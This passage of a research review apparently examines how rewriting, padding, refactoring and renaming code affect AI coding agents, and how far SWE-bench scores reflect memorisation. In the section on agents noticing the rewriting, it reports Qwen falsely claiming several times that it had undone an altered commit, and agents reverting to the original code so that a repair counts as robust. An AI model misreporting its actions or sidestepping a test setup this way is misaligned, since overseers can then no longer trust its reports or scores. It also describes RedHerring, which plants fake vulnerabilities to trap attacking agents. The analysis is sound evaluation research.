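The combination was thus 17 or 18 points worse than the prediction based on points or ratios, and 24 points better than the prediction based on log-odds. Medical researchers face the same choice of scale when they test two treatments alone and together, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction between treatments separately for each of these scales. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* points out that in psychology experiments, two factors can add up on one scale and interact on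 another. A claim that a combination is worse than the sum of its parts is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale.

### The effect of near-perfect scores

The methods disagree so much because agents solved the original puzzles almost every time. Comments raised the failure rate by only one percentage point, from 2% to 3%, but that divided the odds of success by about 1.5. For an agent that solves half its puzzles, the same change in odds would lower the success rate from 50% to 40%.

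A small drop from a solve rate near 100% can hide a lot of extra work. Suppose an agent needs 60,000 tokens to solve a puzzle, plus 40,000 for each kind of inserted code, and has a limit of 200,000. With three kinds it uses 180,000 tokens and succeeds. With four it would need 220,000, so it fails. Each insertion adds the same amount of work, yet the solve rate stays at 100% through the third and falls to zero with the fourth. An unexpectedly large drop in solve rate is therefore weak evidence that the insertions make each other harder to understand.

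Log-odds stretch the scale near 100%, so the prediction depends heavily on the few failures on the original puzzles, about 21 in 1,040 runs. The 90% confidence interval for the original success rate runs from 96.7% to 99.3%. As the original rate rises across that interval, with the other rates held fixed, the log-odds prediction for the combined version falls from 76% to 3%. An original rate of 97.3% would give a prediction of 63%, almost exactly the observed rate.

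The other two predictions vary much less across the same range. Adding points predicts between 77% and 85%, and multiplying ratios predicts between 79% and 85%. If we treat all the rates as independent estimates, the combined version was about 9 to 25 points worse than adding points predicts. So the extra loss in points is probably real, but we cannot tell from the data whether the combination did less harm in log-odds than its parts add up to.

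### Averaging over unlike puzzles

Averaging across puzzles can also make a combination look milder in log-odds than it is. For example, agents might always solve one puzzle, whatever the tool inserts, and solve another in 96% of runs with no insertions, which is odds of 24 to 1. If each of two insertions divides those odds by 6, one insertion lowers the solve rate on the second puzzle to 80% and both lower it to 40%, so the losses in log-odds on that puzzle add up exactly.

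Averaged over the two puzzles, the solve rate is 98% for the originals, 90% with one insertion and 70% with both. Applying the drop in odds from the first insertion a second time gives a prediction of 62% for both. The combination looks milder than predicted only because the rates are averaged over the two puzzles.

The odds ratio is noncollapsible, meaning that its value changes when an analysis separates unlike cases. *Making apples from oranges* explains that this happens even in a perfectly run randomised trial of any size. Losses in percentage points do not have this problem. If the loss from combined transformations equals the sum of their separate losses within each puzzle, the same is true of the average losses.

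Leaving out the three puzzles that require no reading narrows the gap between the log-odds prediction and the result only slightly, from 24 points to 21. But the other 13 puzzles also differ in difficulty, and the models differ in ability, so averaging across them may explain more of the gap. A separate calculation for each puzzle would avoid this problem but would be based on little data, because agents failed on the original version of a typical puzzle only about once in 65 runs.

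### The cost of renaming in clean and cluttered programs

The choice of scale also changes what the renaming results suggest. The table compares programs that have the same insertions, with and without their original names.

| Inserted code | Loss from renaming, in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Comments | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Branches | 4.1 | 0.65 |
| Functions | 4.9 | 0.67 |
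| Loops | 7.3 | 0.58 |
| All four | 8.3 | 0.35 |

Renaming may make every version of the puzzle harder by a similar amount. In log-odds, the loss from renaming shows no clear trend and is nearly the same in the top and bottom rows. In percentage points, renaming did about 12 times as much harm in the most cluttered programs as in the clean ones, but the clean puzzles may be too easy for the added difficulty to show. The larger loss in cluttered programs therefore may not mean that agents use names to tell the puzzle's lines from the padding.

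The close match between 0.31 and 0.35 is partly luck. If we treat the two solve rates behind each figure as independent, the 90% interval for the 0.31 runs from about −0.6 to 1.2, so renaming a clean program could do anything from raising the odds of success to dividing them by more than three. The interval for the 0.35 is narrower, about 0.03 to 0.66. The results are compatible with renaming doing the same harm at every level of clutter or more harm as clutter increases.

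### Comparing equal amounts of inserted code

The tool used fewer insertions of each kind in the combined version to keep the file about the same length, but all three predictions assume that this version contains everything in the four single-kind versions. If it used a quarter as many of each kind, and harm is proportional to the amount, the expected loss would be a quarter of 17.1 points, for a solve rate of about 94%. Calculating in log-odds gives almost the same answer. The actual solve rate of 64.0% is far worse on every scale.

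Harm may not be proportional to the number of loops in a puzzle, though. The first few might do most of the damage, or there might be almost none until there are many. Pharmacologists have the same difficulty with drug doses. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* describes simulations that treat a drug combined with itself as additive, since two half doses make one full dose. The standard method of multiplying survival rates failed this test. It made a drug seem to reinforce itself when a small dose did little and a larger one did a lot, and to weaken itself when the response to the dose was more gradual. Doubling the number of loops could likewise look like a harmful interaction, even though only one kind of code was involved.

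The same principle allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the scale. If the four kinds of insertion differed only in strength, replacing three-quarters of the loops with milder insertions should make a program easier. A mixture of the same total size would then have a solve rate between the 88.5% for loops and the 97.0% for comments. The observed rate was 64.0%, far below that range, which is the best evidence in the experiment that mixing the kinds was itself harmful.

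This argument works only if the combined version doesn't contain more material that is difficult to read than the single-kind versions do. File length is only a rough measure of that, because a reader can skip a comment at a glance but may have to work through a complicated condition. The single-kind versions may also be repetitive. A reader who works out that the outermost of the nine nested loops in *Dynastic* never runs can ignore the other eight, so a version with fewer loops, spread among other insertions, could take longer to read.

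The amount of rewritten code also matters when comparing experiments. Mahmud and colleagues found small losses after light rewriting, but this is little evidence of how much harm heavier combinations would do.

### Combining refactorings from real projects

Zhu and colleagues, who found a large loss from renaming in vulnerability analysis, mainly studied refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Moving repeated lines into a shared function is one example. To find common refactorings, they started with 702,062 commits, which are recorded changes to a project. They kept only C and C++ commits and removed duplicates and very small changes, which left 2,047. A language model then described up to three reusable changes in each commit, leaving out simple renamings and new features.

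Grouping similar descriptions produced 48 kinds of change. Zhu and colleagues tested the 21 most common, which covered 84% of the commits. A language model applied each one to the CyberGym projects. The team then rebuilt each project, ran its tests and checked that the known flaw still caused a crash. These solve rates are averages over the 21 refactorings, each applied separately:

| Model and scaffold | Original | Refactored |
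|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 12% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 6% |
| Average | 32.8% | 20.4% |

The average fell for all six pairs. Four of the 21 individual refactorings raised the rate for at least one of the models in Claude Code, but none of them raised it for the other three pairs.

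To test combinations, Zhu and colleagues chose three refactorings and applied them to the same projects one after another. GPT-5.6 Sol produced these results:

| Refactorings applied | Average solve rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | |
| One | 34.4% | 33.3–36.7% |
| Two | 26.7% | 23.3–30.0% |
| Three | 20.0% | |

As refactorings are combined, the agent's success rate keeps falling, but by less than their separate effects would predict. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless say that the harm compounds. Each refactoring alone lowered the rate by about 29 points, so adding the losses predicts a drop of 87 points for all three, which is more than the starting rate. Multiplying ratios predicts a rate of 10%, and adding log-odds predicts about 5%. The observed rate was 20.0%, higher than all of these predictions. The puzzle combination, by contrast, did more harm than adding points or multiplying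 ratios predicted.

The refactorings may have caused failures on many of the same tasks. If one change already makes an agent fail a task, a second change can do no further harm there. The tasks the agent still solves may also be the easiest in any form.

Two Claude models showed the opposite pattern with a different pair of refactorings. Claude Opus 5 solved 26.7% of the original tasks, 30.0% after one refactoring and 23.3% after the other. Adding the two percentage-point changes gives an expected rate of 26.7% for both refactorings together, but the model solved only 16.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10.0%, compared with an expected 23.3%.

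These comparisons rest on very few tasks. Zhu and colleagues describe a selection of 186, but their measurements of changed lines cover only 17 or 18 for each refactoring. The combinations appear to have been tested on only 10 tasks, with three runs each, because their solve rates are all multiples of 3.3 points, or one run in 30. If the agents had attempted all 186 tasks, the rates would move in steps of about 0.2 points.

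On 10 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19 of 30 runs with the original code, 10 or 11 after one refactoring and 6 after all three. Each task accounts for 10 percentage points of the success rate, so one or two unusual tasks could explain the difference between one refactoring and three. Even if we treat the 30 runs as independent, the 90% interval for the change from 33.3% to 20.0% extends from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 32. The evidence that single refactorings do harm is stronger, since all 21 lowered this agent's success rate. It is plausible but unproven that combining them does further harm, and the log-odds prediction is too uncertain to rule out that the harms simply add on the log-odds scale.

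Zhu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the size of a change and the harm it did, even though the median number of changed lines ranged from 154 for one refactoring to 7,215 for another. But this compares different kinds of change, so more changes of the same kind could still do more harm.

### Up to ten transformations in a row

A larger experiment also found that each extra transformation tended to cost less than the ones before. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, gave agents a Java project, a description of a bug and its location. The agent had to write a test that made the bug visible. They tested 1, 3, 5 and 10 transformations, with 100 cases for each number and the same type of bug throughout. These results come from runs in which the agent also received a list of the functions that execute on the way to the bug:

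| Transformations | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Average of six agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 65% | 42.3% |
| 10 | 59% | 39.2% |

The average score fell by nearly 10 points between one transformation and three, but by only about 3 between five and ten. The best agent's losses per transformation, measured in log-odds, also shrank as more were applied. With 100 cases, its overall fall of 21 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3-point difference between three and five transformations easily could be.

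Some bugs appear only after a program has run through a long path of functions. The best agent's success rate fell from 80% on the shortest paths to 52% on the longest. Qi and colleagues used the same mix of short and long paths for each number of transformations, so path length cannot explain the results in the table.

Differences other than the number of transformations could explain the results. All cases with the same number of transformations used one fixed sequence, so a longer sequence could contain kinds of change that a shorter one lacked. Longer sequences also tended to add more code. One of the ten kinds of transformation changes which inputs trigger the bug, so it can make the task harder however well the agent reads the code. The comparison included no untransformed version, so the effect of the first transformation is unknown. Qi and colleagues say that their results describe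 these particular sequences and cannot separate the contribution of each transformation.

### Testing two changes separately and together

The cleanest experiments test the original code, each change alone, and both together. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) did this in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* with renaming and control-flow flattening, which breaks a function into pieces and adds code that decides which piece runs next. They asked seven small models to predict the output of 20 short functions, and compared the results with those of 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Five of the models were right less than 16% of the time on the original code, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The table shows the other two models and the students.

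| | Original | Renamed | Flattened | Both, predicted by adding points | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 57.0% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 37.6% | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 34.2% | 32.4% | 31.1% |

The combination scored slightly worse than predicted in every row, but by less than 4 points. Log-odds give almost the same predictions, because the scores are far from 0% and 100% and the losses are modest. The experiment avoids the disagreement that makes the puzzle results so hard to interpret. However, it covers only 20 functions, and none of the models could run code.

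In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested two further changes, encrypting the text strings and rewriting the control flow, on 100 Java methods whose names an obfuscator had already replaced. The models had to identify which names in each method were replacements. On a combined measure of missed names and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, Qwen scored 38.4 with renaming alone, 37.5 after adding string encryption, 33.9 after adding new control flow, and 29.5 after adding both. If the two separate losses simply added up, the score with both would be 32.9, so the combination did more harm than expected. For OLMo, the predicted score was 45.2 and the actual score was 46.6, so the combination did slightly less harm than expected.

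When the models had to suggest meaningful names, the pattern reversed. The combination did slightly less harm than predicted for Qwen and slightly more for OLMo. Queyrut and colleagues conclude that the interaction depends on the model and the measure. All of these differences are under 4 points.

### Order, overlap and a better experiment

The order of transformations can change how much of the program a reader has to examine. If a tool inserts a loop that never runs and then puts a branch inside it, a reader who dismisses the loop can ignore the branch too, but would have to examine the same branch separately if it were in working code. The puzzle experiment used only one order, so it cannot show how much the order matters.

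One transformation can also undo or hide another. The automatic obfuscator replaces all the names, so renaming them first should have little effect, and it lowered the solve rate by only a further 1.3 points. The rate also had little room to fall, because most of the remaining successes came from the three puzzles that require no reading. A small additional loss in such a case is poor evidence that the added transformation is harmless.

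To isolate the effect of combining transformations, researchers would need to vary the amount of inserted code separately from the number of kinds. They could test each of the four kinds at 10, 20 and 40 insertions, each of the six possible pairs at 20 insertions of each kind, and all four kinds together at 10 each. Including the original, each puzzle would have 20 versions, fewer than the 24 in the existing experiment.

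The versions with 10 insertions of one kind would show the effect of each part of the four-way mixture separately, and the versions with 40 would show the effect of the same total amount without mixing. Because insertions differ in length, the tool would also have to match the number of tokens, for example by choosing loops and functions of similar size. Each version should have several copies with different random positions and orders, so that one confusing placement does not determine the result.

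Researchers should choose puzzles that agents solve perhaps 60% to 80% of the time, which leaves room for both small and large losses. They should also use many more than 16, so that they can compare versions of each puzzle before averaging. If 10 insertions of each kind still did more harm than 40 of the worst kind, mixing would be harmful in itself, whichever scale the researchers used. If the harm fell between that of 40 insertions of the mildest kind and 40 of the worst, the large loss in the original experiment would more likely have come from the amount or placement of the inserted code.

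## What agents do differently on rewritten code, and why they fail

To complete a task, an agent has to find the relevant code, read it, work out what is wrong, test that idea and submit an answer before its budget runs out. Rewriting the code can cause trouble at any of these steps. Researchers found in their experiment logs that most of the extra work goes into finding and reading code. Failed runs mostly end when the agent runs out of budget or stops early with a wrong answer.

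### Searching through padded programs

Honarvar and colleagues counted the commands that agents ran on three versions of their capture-the-flag puzzles. Each column covers 1,040 runs. For the first two versions, `grep` was not on the list of the ten most common commands, so the table gives the highest count it could have had.

| Command | What it does | Original | Renamed | All four insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
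| `python3` | Runs code | 1,873 | 1,953 | 2,882 |
| `cat` | Prints a whole file | 1,138 | 1,148 | 1,129 |
| `grep` | Searches for text | 26 at most | 29 at most | 1,786 |
| `sed` | Prints or edits chosen lines | 124 | 103 | 943 |
| `head` | Prints the start of a file | 38 | 40 | 190 |
| All commands | | 4,440 | 4,535 | 8,776 |

Agents used about 4.3 commands per run on the original puzzles, 4.4 after renaming, and 8.4 on the version with added loops, branches, functions and comments. The renamed programs were still short enough to print and read whole. In the padded programs, about two-thirds of the increase came from agents searching for particular words and reading a few lines at a time. They printed whole files no more often than before.

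In one run on *Primary Knowledge*, whose code had new names and all four insertions, DeepSeek searched for `bytes_to_long` and two similar conversion functions. It then printed lines 115 to 125 to see the code around a match. Library functions keep their names, so DeepSeek could skip the inserted code by guessing which ones an encryption program would call.

Models that used more commands were not necessarily more successful. On the version with all four insertions, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 7.2 tool calls per run and Kimi K2 averaged 11.4, but Gemini had the best results overall.

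### Finding code in a renamed repository

Renaming alone can make agents do much more work in large projects. Chen and colleagues sorted agents' actions on SWE-bench Verified into six types: moving between folders, searching, reading, running small experiments, editing and testing. When the researchers applied all their code changes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average rose from 46 actions per task to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 11 to 20. The first four types, all forms of exploration, made up 83.6% of DeepSeek's extra actions and 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Renaming alone raised DeepSeek's average to 98.

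Small experiments made up 31.4% of DeepSeek's extra actions but only 3.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's, which were mostly searches and reads. DeepSeek also lost fewer points, and Chen and colleagues suggest that exploring more makes an agent more robust. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does not fit this explanation. It went from 51 actions to 92 and still lost the most points, although Chen and colleagues tested it only on the tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

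Token use grew faster than the number of actions. Both DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini read about 3.5 times as many tokens as before, because the scaffold resends the model the whole record of the run at each step. If every step adds one page to the record, a 10-step run involves reading 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 pages, and a 20-step run 210 pages. Moderate extra searching can therefore use up a token budget quickly.

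One task concerned the display methods that Django generates, such as `get_status_display`. Django overwrote a programmer's own version of such a method. With the original names, the agent searched Django's database code for methods of this form and found the line that installs them. It saw that Django never checked whether the method already existed, and added a check.

With the new names, the method pattern was `render_%s_label` and the code was in a folder called `storage_engine`. The agent listed folders and searched source files and tests before it found the right file. It then read the surrounding code and set up a small example to confirm what the methods did. It submitted the same repair as before, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

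The bug report also used the new names, so its words still matched the code, but the agent had lost the familiar vocabulary and layout of Django. This case was extreme, since the average number of actions roughly doubled for DeepSeek and rose less for the other models.

In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the right code harder to find by restructuring projects. They routed imports through chains of intermediate files, moved constants into separate data files, renamed the file that needed repair, and put near-copies of it nearby. Across eight models, the average number of files opened per task rose from 4.8 to 13.2, and the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. On the original projects, GPT-5 had opened only one file in more than half of its successful runs.

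Some of the extra reading was unavoidable, because following an import now meant going through several files. But agents also tended to keep exploring instead of starting to edit, which Li and colleagues call exploration drift. Agents did better when they received hints about the project's structure or had to summarise it before starting the repair, so they could evidently use this information once they had it in one place. These rewrites make a project harder for anyone to follow, so the drop in performance does not measure only reliance on surface cues.

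*RepoNav* (2026) describes agents that find the correct file in an ordinary project but settle on its most prominent function without checking the others. A decoy method with a name from the bug report would presumably make this mistake more likely.

### Extra cost in successful runs

Agents often spend more on rewritten code even when they succeed. Mahmud and colleagues compared the cost of successful repairs before and after rewriting a small share of each project. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose by between 4.0% and 22.9% in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, and none of these increases is likely to be due to chance. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE agent.

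Rewriting the code raised the number of steps on SWE-bench Verified by at most 9.9%, so much of the added cost came from handling more text at each step. Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten projects, but it wrote more than twice as much per step, and its total cost rose by 4.0%.

Drăgoi found only weak signs of extra effort in Java repairs. These are the increases when all the changes were applied:

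| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | −1.2% | +2.8% |
| Searches | +14.6% | +13.5% |
| Lines read | +15.7% | +14.3% |

Only the increase in lines read by Claude Code was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.048). It is based on the 13 tasks for which Drăgoi had logs. Drăgoi made 18 comparisons of this kind, so chance alone would produce about one such result. The cost stayed within 7% of the original for both agents.

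Differences between runs of the same task were much larger. On one fully rewritten task, the ten runs used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens, yet all got the same score. Codex's use of input tokens also varied significantly more from run to run on the fully rewritten versions. Drăgoi suggests that the agent sometimes had more trouble finding the relevant code, but it may also have had to read long error messages after a mistake.

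Chen and colleagues also found cases where agents used more actions or tokens on rewritten code with little or no loss of performance. When answering questions about repositories instead of repairing them, DeepSeek took 43% more actions, but its average score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4. On held-out repair tasks, GPT-5.4-mini used 22% more input tokens and solved as many tasks as on the original code.

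### Following a false lead

Mahmud and colleagues also closely read the logs of 20 repair runs. In one run, Claude Opus searched Open Library's code for a word from the bug report. Decoys containing the word filled the results, and Opus lost track of the code it needed.

In another case, Kimi K2.5 was repairing pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, when it ran one of the project's tests and the test failed. The rewriting tool had split a message in the code under test into two joined strings, which did not change the program's behavior. The failure was evidence that Kimi's repair was wrong, but Kimi blamed the split string rather than its own edit and submitted the incorrect repair.

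These cases are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. The team picked 12 runs for features such as a large drop in performance or unusually high cost. They found the other eight by using a language model to look for failures in which the rewriting had probably interfered. Some of the problems had nothing to do with rewriting. On a task from the forum program NodeBB, three agents got stuck in a loop because the bug report contained contradictory instructions.

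Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, tested agents on programs so short that they had little trouble finding the code. They planted 610 one-line bugs in solutions to programming exercises, rewrote each program in five ways, and asked agents to name the faulty line. Without running any code, agents based on Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 named the correct line in 99.9%, 96.7% and 97.9% of the rewritten programs, respectively.

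Renaming variables and inserting distracting code hardly affected these results. Accuracy fell by up to 3.8 points when the rewriting changed the form of loops and added double negations to conditions. In most of the new errors, the agents mistook a doubly negated condition for the bug. They were looking for one planted bug in each program, and a condition like `if not not (x > 0)` looks like a mistake even though it is harmless.

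The agents could correct many of these errors by running the program. When Daxerer and colleagues encouraged them to run it, Luna and Qwen made over 60% fewer errors on the rewritten programs, but the three agents used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. Luna and Qwen got most of this benefit when running code was optional.

These models are newer than those in the puzzle experiment, and the programs typically had fewer than 20 lines before rewriting. The high scores suggest that current models seldom misread a short program when given all of it. In large projects, more of the difficulty probably comes from finding the right pieces of code and connecting them.

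### Agents that notice the rewriting

Agents sometimes realise that someone has altered the code. While working on the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax M2.5 checked the project's history and saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code. It undid that commit before making its repair. Qwen did the same in the plotting library Matplotlib, after falsely claiming several times that it had.

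If a repair made this way passes the tests, it counts as a success on rewritten code, even though the agent worked on the original. This makes agents look more robust than they would be in a project with no clean version to go back to.

In a different run on qutebrowser, Opus worked out that some complicated conditions were always true and simplified them as part of its repair. This took considerable effort, and every unnecessary edit risks breaking something. MiniMax once avoided the altered files and looked for information elsewhere in the project, which also took longer. Agents do not always notice that code has been altered. In a run on Requests, a Python library for web connections, Opus read altered code several times without mentioning that it looked odd.

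### Running out of budget or stopping with a wrong answer

In the puzzle experiment, 97.9% of failed runs hit the token limit, 1.1% ended with three wrong flags, and 1% hit the message limit. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the rewriting usually made agents work harder rather than reason incorrectly.

One of DeepSeek's attempts at an obfuscated puzzle fits this explanation. The model quickly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to decompress it, but the script had a syntax error. DeepSeek tried several other approaches before writing a script that worked, and by then it had too few tokens left to finish. In another run on the same puzzle, its first script worked and it solved the rest fairly easily.

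The 97.9% figure covers all 24 versions of the puzzles, and about 85% of the failures came from the 12 obfuscated versions. Honarvar and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the combined insertions, but we can calculate a minimum. Of about 10,900 failures in total, roughly 230 had a cause other than the token limit. The two unobfuscated versions with all four insertions had about 835 failures. Even if all 230 were among them, the token limit would still have caused more than 70% of the failures on those versions.

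Zhu and colleagues found a very different pattern in vulnerability analysis. They examined 109 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on refactored versions of six tasks that it had solved in their original form. In 80% of the failures, the agent produced an input that did not trigger the flaw and then stopped. In the other 20%, it ran out of budget. The failed runs averaged 7,091 output tokens, compared with 8,685 for the successful runs on the original code.

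The agent had a script for testing its inputs and was told to stop once the program crashed. So in some of these "wrong answers", the agent may have stopped trying after the script showed that its input had failed.

An agent that runs out of tokens may just have had more work to do, which a larger budget would cover. If an agent instead stops early with a wrong answer, it has probably pursued a wrong hypothesis, and a larger budget will help only if it abandons that hypothesis.

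False leads can also use up an agent's budget. Zhu and colleagues compared two consecutive versions of the networking library Mongoose that had the same flaw. In the newer version, a developer had moved two lines into a shared function, which put two related function calls in separate files. GPT-5.6 Sol found the flaw in the older version, but in the newer one it failed to connect the two calls and pursued false leads until its budget ran out.

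*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a defence that exploits this problem by planting fake vulnerabilities in a project. The fakes are written in the project's own style and placed behind conditions that are hard to evaluate. An agent that finds one can spend its budget trying to reach code that never runs, or report the fake as a real flaw.

The type of task also affects how a failed run ends. A flag usually has a recognisable form, such as `picoCTF{...}`, so an agent without one can detect that it has not finished. In vulnerability analysis, an agent can submit any file as its answer. This difference may partly explain the contrast between the two experiments.

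### What more money and more reasoning recover

Giving agents a larger budget is a better way to distinguish failures caused by extra work from those caused by false leads. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with budgets from $1 to $8 per task, on the original code and on six of the most harmful refactorings. On the original code, the solve rate stopped rising at $2, the standard budget. On the refactored code, it rose from about 30% at $2 to about 42% at $4 and then levelled off. The gap in solve rate between original and refactored code was about 34 percentage points at $2 and still about 20 at $8.

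The larger budget therefore recovered about two-fifths of the loss, roughly what the failure types predict. At $2, about 70% of the runs on refactored code failed. If one in five of those failures came from running out of money, fixing them all would raise the solve rate by 14 points, to about 44%. The close match is partly luck, since the failure types come from only six tasks and cover all 21 refactorings. But it supports the idea that a larger budget helps agents finish the extra work and does little for agents following a false lead.

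More reasoning helped even less. With the budget fixed at $2, the solve rate on the original code rose from 20.0% with no reasoning to 63.3% at the high setting, then fell to 58.3% at the maximum, probably because reasoning used up too much of the budget. On the refactored code, the highest solve rate was 33.2%, at the maximum setting. Le and colleagues similarly found diminishing returns from very long reasoning about obfuscated code, although their models were small and could not run code.

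Letting the agent clean up refactored code first also recovered little. The cleanup regained an average of only 3.5 points, even when the agent knew which refactoring Zhu and colleagues had used, compared with 25.9 points on simple changes such as renaming. Choosing better names is probably easier than working out which parts of a reorganised program to put back together.

Nobody has run a similar budget test on the padded puzzles. Honarvar and colleagues say that a larger limit would be worth trying but expensive. It is plausible but unproven that the agents would have solved most of those puzzles with more tokens.

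## Telling memory of known code from reading it

Models have memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, and agents solve fewer of its tasks when researchers change the names in the projects. The drop could occur because the changes make the memorised material less useful, but the experiment that tested this most directly was too small to settle the question. The type of memory also matters, because a memorised fix helps with only one bug, while knowledge of how a library such as Django is organised can help with others.

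### Asking a model for the fix

In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 knew each task's number, description, fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details, changing its approach after each answer. Another model judged how much new information the answers contained, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. For some tasks, each of the three questioned models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description.

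Given only the task number `django__django-11099`, Gemini replied that Django's username check accepted a line break at the end of a name, and it gave the fix with the correct line numbers. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. When asked about a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude quoted verbatim a comment from the deleted code.

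Given part of a bug report about logging in to Django without a username, GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines that the fix adds, which stop the login early if the username or password is missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines at the top of the method, before the code that looks for the username under another name. On a site that identifies users by email address, its version would reject a login that supplied the address as `email`. An agent that remembered the fix this way would still have to read the method to put the lines in the right place.

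Persistent questioning can uncover memories that a single question would miss, but it cannot show how often those memories help in an ordinary run. A model that fails to recall a fix may still have seen it in training.

OpenAI did find signs that memory affects scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, usually because the tests require something the bug report leaves out. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark.

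Chen and colleagues had human experts question the models in their renaming experiment. The experts revealed each bug report piece by piece, from general to specific, and checked whether the model supplied details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled changed lines or details of the tests on more than 18%.

The lower figure is better evidence that the model remembered fixes, because the higher one includes tasks where the model only named the right file or described the right repair. A programmer who knows Django could sometimes do either from half a bug report. Even the lower figure may include some guesses, since about a third of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified change only one or two lines.

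### Naming the faulty file without seeing the project

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed repair. They also deleted the functions that a fix had changed, asked models to write them again, and measured what share of the five-token sequences in the new code also appeared in the published version.

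| Source of the tasks | Correct file named | Highest code overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 35.0% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 28.9% |
| Newer tasks from three of the same projects | 50–68% | 18.3% |
| Tasks from pandas and PyTorch | Below 53% | 17.7% |

On newer tasks from Django, SymPy and scikit-learn, the models still named the right file fairly often, which suggests they knew how these projects were organised. But the code overlap fell by about half, to the level of the outside projects, as one would expect if the models had memorised some of the older code.

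About 27% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified contain the path of a file that needs repair, but the ranking stayed the same when Liang and colleagues excluded those reports.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The newer tasks postdate SWE-bench but not necessarily the models' training, so the training data may include some of those fixes too. The pandas and PyTorch tasks came from the earliest reports available, so if files have moved since then, a model that has learned the current layout would give the wrong answer.

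Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on two Claude models. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, another collection of bug reports, and with tasks that SWE-rebench had gathered in January and September 2025. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024:

| Collection | Named every file, report only | Named at least one, report only | Named at least one, with file list |
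|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first column of results, where the model named every file the fix changed about five times as often on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. It named at least one of the files only 1.7 times as often. Naming every file is harder when a fix changes several. On SWE-bench Verified, the model named every file almost as often as it named at least one, so most of those fixes probably change a single file. The wide gap between the two measures on BeetleBox suggests that fixes there change more files.

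The last column shows how much of the advantage came from knowing the layout. Once the model had a list of the project's files, it did slightly better on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. An agent can get this list with one command, so part of the advantage should disappear in a normal run. The September tasks remained harder, but there were only 50 of them.

### Comparing repairs with the published fix

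Researchers can also check finished work for copying. *SWE Atlas*, by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), is a collection of tasks that includes reorganising code and writing tests. For each successful attempt, they compared the lines the agent added with those added in the reference solution. They divided the number of lines that appeared in both by the number of distinct lines across the two, so a score of 1 means identical additions.

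When reorganising code, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average score of 0.51 and GPT-5.4 had 0.35. The averages for test-writing tasks were between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly wrote their own solutions, because copying would have produced many scores near 1.

They also say that the agents shared a third to half of their added lines with the reference solution, which understates the overlap. If two solutions each add 100 lines and share 68, they contain 132 distinct lines in total, so the score is 68 / 132, or about 0.51. A score of 0.35 means that about 52 of 100 lines match.

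High overlap isn't good evidence of memory in these tasks, because moving existing code to a new file produces the same added lines whoever does it. Low overlap doesn't rule out memory either, since an agent might remember which file to change, or the idea behind a fix, and write the code afresh. Measuring overlap can detect long copied passages, but it is little help with a two-line repair that any competent programmer would write the same way.

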